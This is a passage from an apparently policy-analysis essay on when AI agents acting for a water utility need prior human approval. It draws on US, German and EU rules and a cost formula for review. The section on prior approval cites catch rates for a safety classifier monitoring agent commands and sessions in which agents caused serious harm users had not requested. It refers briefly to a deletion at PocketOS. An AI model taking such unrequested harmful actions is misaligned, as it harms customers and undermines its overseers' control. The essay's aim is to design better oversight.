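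Whether a system affected people's rights helped determine what kind of care the 2024 memo required. The memo put extra duties on rights-impacting systems, such as telling people about decisions against them, which would make little sense for a system that monitors a dam.

Under the 2025 memo, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects any of the listed interests, such as credit, jobs or critical infrastructure. Human oversight doesn't change this classification, so an agency can't exempt a system by adding a token reviewer. The agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. People affected by its decisions should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

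OMB doesn't require a human to approve each action. In a footnote, it explains that waiting for approval wouldn't be feasible when an automated safety mechanism must act at once to prevent harm, though the agency using the mechanism must still arrange suitable oversight. The relays that cut off customers to save a power grid would fit this description.

### Legal discretion in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (text reprinted in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). These requirements are unrelated to harm. An authority has discretion if it may choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, for example because the law says it "may" revoke a licence. It has a margin of appreciation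 if it has the last word on whether a condition is met, as examiners often do when they mark an oral exam.

Under the discretion criterion, a machine can apply a rule but shouldn't make a choice that the legislature left to an official. In practice this has allowed very little automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) names broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as the main examples. Legal scholars also cite traffic lights, since a red light is legally an order to everyone who approaches it.

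A decision can involve no discretion and still seriously affect someone's life. A German driver who reaches eight penalty points must lose their licence, even if they drive for a living. The law gives the authority no discretion, so section 35a would not prevent full automation if a statute allowed it. A stakes rule would require a human to decide the same case, though that person could check the facts but could not make an exception.

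The criterion can also fail where the authority has no discretion, because some questions with only one legally correct answer are still hard. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". A court can fully review whether one exists, so the authority has no discretion, but finding the answer takes judgement that can't be reduced to a simple program. In a borderline case, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero, the facts leave only one lawful option. Automation may then be lawful, but somebody first has to recognise that no other option is.

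Two related German rules deal with unusual cases better. Taxpayers can use a special field in their tax return to ask for an official to look at it before the decision, so human review isn't required for everybody. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 drops the ban on automating discretion. It requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings with a person, whose contact details must be easy to find.

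### The EU's list of areas

Annex III of the EU's 2024 AI Act lists areas in which the Act treats AI systems as high-risk. These include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and public benefits, as well as safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example of such a component. The legislators evidently did not think that machines could safely be left alone with things.

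Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it, but they don't have to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. In most cases two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

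People still get special treatment within the list. Another provision lets the maker of a listed system avoid the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start for the Annex III areas in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026). The Council adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026). They took effect on 27 July and left the Act's risk-based structure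 intact (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*, 2026).

A list is easy to apply because a company can usually tell which area it works in. But it classifies whole systems, so the same duties cover an agent's trivial actions and its dangerous ones. It also leaves out whatever its drafters didn't think of. For example, an agent that disconnects a private water company's customers for unpaid bills isn't clearly in any listed area, because it isn't a safety component and the item on essential services is about public benefits.

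### Eight actions under six criteria

The table applies each criterion to the water company. "Agent" means the agent may act alone, and "human" means a human must decide first. The test for reversibility is whether the company can restore the valve or record, because software can check that. For stakes, "human" corresponds to Canada's two upper levels. The test for discretion is whether a written rule settles what to do. The last column shows only whether the AI Act's list covers the action, because the Act requires oversight of listed systems, not approval of each step.

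| Action | Target test | Effect test | Reversibility | Stakes | Discretion | EU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Restart a telemetry server | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Depends |
| (b) Lower pressure at night | Agent | Depends | Agent | Agent | Human | Probably |
| (c) Close a street valve for a burst | Agent | Human | Agent | Agent | Depends | Probably |
| (d) Close a household's valve for arrears | Human | Human | Agent | Human | Human | Probably not |
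| (e) Delete old meter readings | Agent | Depends | Human | Agent | Agent | No |
| (f) Merge two customer records | Unclear | Depends | Depends | Depends | Agent | No |
| (g) Score customers for arrears | Human | Depends | Agent | Depends | Agent | Probably |
| (h) Waive a late fee | Human | Depends | Agent | Agent | Human | No |

The worst single result is for (d), where a reversibility rule lets the agent cut off a family's water because an engineer can reopen the valve in a minute. A company could correct this by counting the days without water as irreversible, but then it would have to count the hours without water in (c) the same way, and the agent couldn't stop the burst. Stakes separate the two cases better, because a few hours without water are a moderate harm for most households and an indefinite disconnection is a serious one.

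Reversibility is a better criterion than the target test for deletions such as (e), as it would have been at PocketOS. The stakes column permits the deletion because most old readings are worthless, but a criterion based on the average case usually doesn't account for the 80 customers disputing a bill.

The discretion criterion has a flaw when an agent merges records. Whether two records belong to the same person is a question of fact with one right answer, so it involves no discretion, and the criterion allows the agent to act alone even when it doesn't know the answer. The company would still need to hold cases marked "unknown" for a human.

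The discretion criterion is strictest on (b), which hardly anybody would call an action on a person, because someone has to decide how much pressure top-floor residents should lose to reduce leakage. But a human could set a minimum pressure once, and the agent could then adjust the pumps every night. A human could also set the rules for waiving fees in advance. The criterion is therefore more useful for identifying choices that a human should make in advance than for deciding which individual actions to hold for approval.

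### When prior approval pays

None of these criteria accounts for how well the reviewer does the job. A simple calculation can. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the chance that a reviewer catches it. Prior approval then prevents an average loss of *p × L × c* per action. It is worth having if that exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay:

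*p × L × c > review + delay*

If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $50. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. At those rates, a reviewer would save $6.80 per action and the classifier would save $44.50. Only six of the 1,053 commands (0.57%) got past the classifier but were caught by the testers. Adding a reviewer behind the classifier would therefore save about another $0.28 per action, which pays for 17 seconds of the reviewer's time at a dollar a minute.

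| Chance of harm | Loss | Expected loss | Saved by a reviewer alone | Saved by the classifier alone | Extra saved by a reviewer after the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 | $6.80 | $44.50 | $0.28 |
| 0.01% | $50,000 | $5 | $0.68 | $4.45 | $0.03 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $100 | $13.60 | $89 | $0.57 |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $5,000 | $680 | $4,450 | $28 |

For routine commands, the second check is hardly worth the time a click takes. With $5 million at risk, it justifies 28 minutes of a reviewer's time, and a reviewer who spent that long on one command would surely catch more than 0.57% of the dangerous ones. This fits Anthropic's advice, which is still that users should review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

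The catch rates come from an experiment, but Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and an AI model did the grading, so the difference may not be entirely due to the classifier.

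Delay can matter more than anything else in the formula. Suppose the agent picks the wrong street valve in 1% of bursts, at a cost of $5,000, and an engineer would catch 80% of those mistakes. Approval would save $40 per burst on average. If the engineer takes 20 minutes to answer and the water does another $3,000 of damage in that time, the agent should go ahead without waiting for approval.

Disconnecting a bakery for debt is the opposite case, because waiting costs almost nothing. Suppose 5% of proposed disconnections are mistakes and each would cost the bakery $2,000. A 15-minute review that catches 80% of them saves an average of $80 per case and costs $15. A nine-second review that catches 10% saves $10 and costs 15 cents. The quick review saves more per dollar spent, but the longer one leaves the company and the bakery together about $55 better off per case. A company should therefore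 compare net savings rather than rates of return.

The formula leaves out the loss when a reviewer or classifier blocks a harmless action, which a complete calculation would subtract. It also requires a value for *p*, which a company can estimate after thousands of similar actions but not for something its agent has never done before.

### Why a price may not be enough

Many people will object that a right should be protected even when protecting it is expensive. The household in (d) loses its water, while the company pays for the review, so a company that counts only its own costs will review too little. Counting everybody's losses corrects that, but the formula would then give a consultant who works from home a more careful review than a pensioner, because a wrongful disconnection costs the consultant more money. Someone who is treated unjustly also has a complaint even if the loss is small.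 Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe a similar idea in German law, fairness in the individual case, as a reason why police decisions need specific analysis while tax assessments can be routine.

Courts do weigh harms and burdens when they decide how much procedure a right requires, though. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments, because a person with no other income may be unable to live while waiting for an appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that the government could stop disability benefits before a full hearing. The court used nearly the same terms as the formula, but without dollar amounts. It compared the importance of the benefit, the risk of error and the likely value of more procedure with the burden on the government.

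The court took the person's right to a hearing as given and decided only when it had to happen, which is a sensible limit on the formula. A rule based on rights would keep notice, reasons, a chance to answer and access to someone who can reverse the decision, even where the burden outweighs the benefit. It would also keep absolute bans, such as the English ban on disconnecting homes for debt, however profitable an exception might be. If the argument from dignity is right, it would also keep prior approval for decisions that judge a person. Above this minimum, the formula is a good way to decide where ten reviewers should spend their day.

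### Combining the criteria

Since each criterion fails on different actions, a company might combine them, but the result depends heavily on how it does so. If a human must decide whenever either the target test or reversibility calls for one, the water company has to review (d), (e), (g), (h) and some of the merges in (f). That is more than half of the list, and some of those reviews are needless. If a human must decide only when both criteria call for one, nothing on the list clearly qualifies, and the agent can take harmful actions such as cutting off the household without review.

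A better combination would use reversibility to determine whether a human must approve the action beforehand, and the effect on people to determine whether anyone is entitled to notice, reasons and an appeal. The agent would then close the street valve at once and text the sixty households. It would need approval to delete meter readings permanently, even if no customer ever noticed. It could waive late fees without approval, but a customer who asked for a waiver and didn't get one could appeal to a person.

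This combination works for disconnection only if the company measures reversibility by what happens to the household. One way is to compare how long a correction takes with how long the person can wait without serious harm. If an appeal takes two weeks and a family can't manage two days without water, the disconnection can't be reversed in time, so a human has to decide first. Someone refused a fee waiver can wait two weeks, so later review is enough.

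The comparison gives companies a reason to speed up their appeals, because faster appeals let them automate more. It also gives them a reason to promise faster appeals than they deliver, so someone outside the company would have to check the actual times. The second period is much shorter for some people, such as patients on home dialysis, and the company may not know who they are.

The 2025 American memo already makes a somewhat similar division, requiring testing for all high-impact uses and appeals for the people affected. Its weak point is the exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and small pilot projects are exempt from most of the rules. Where law and policy allow, the agency has to publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, but one of its own officials decides whether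 to grant it.
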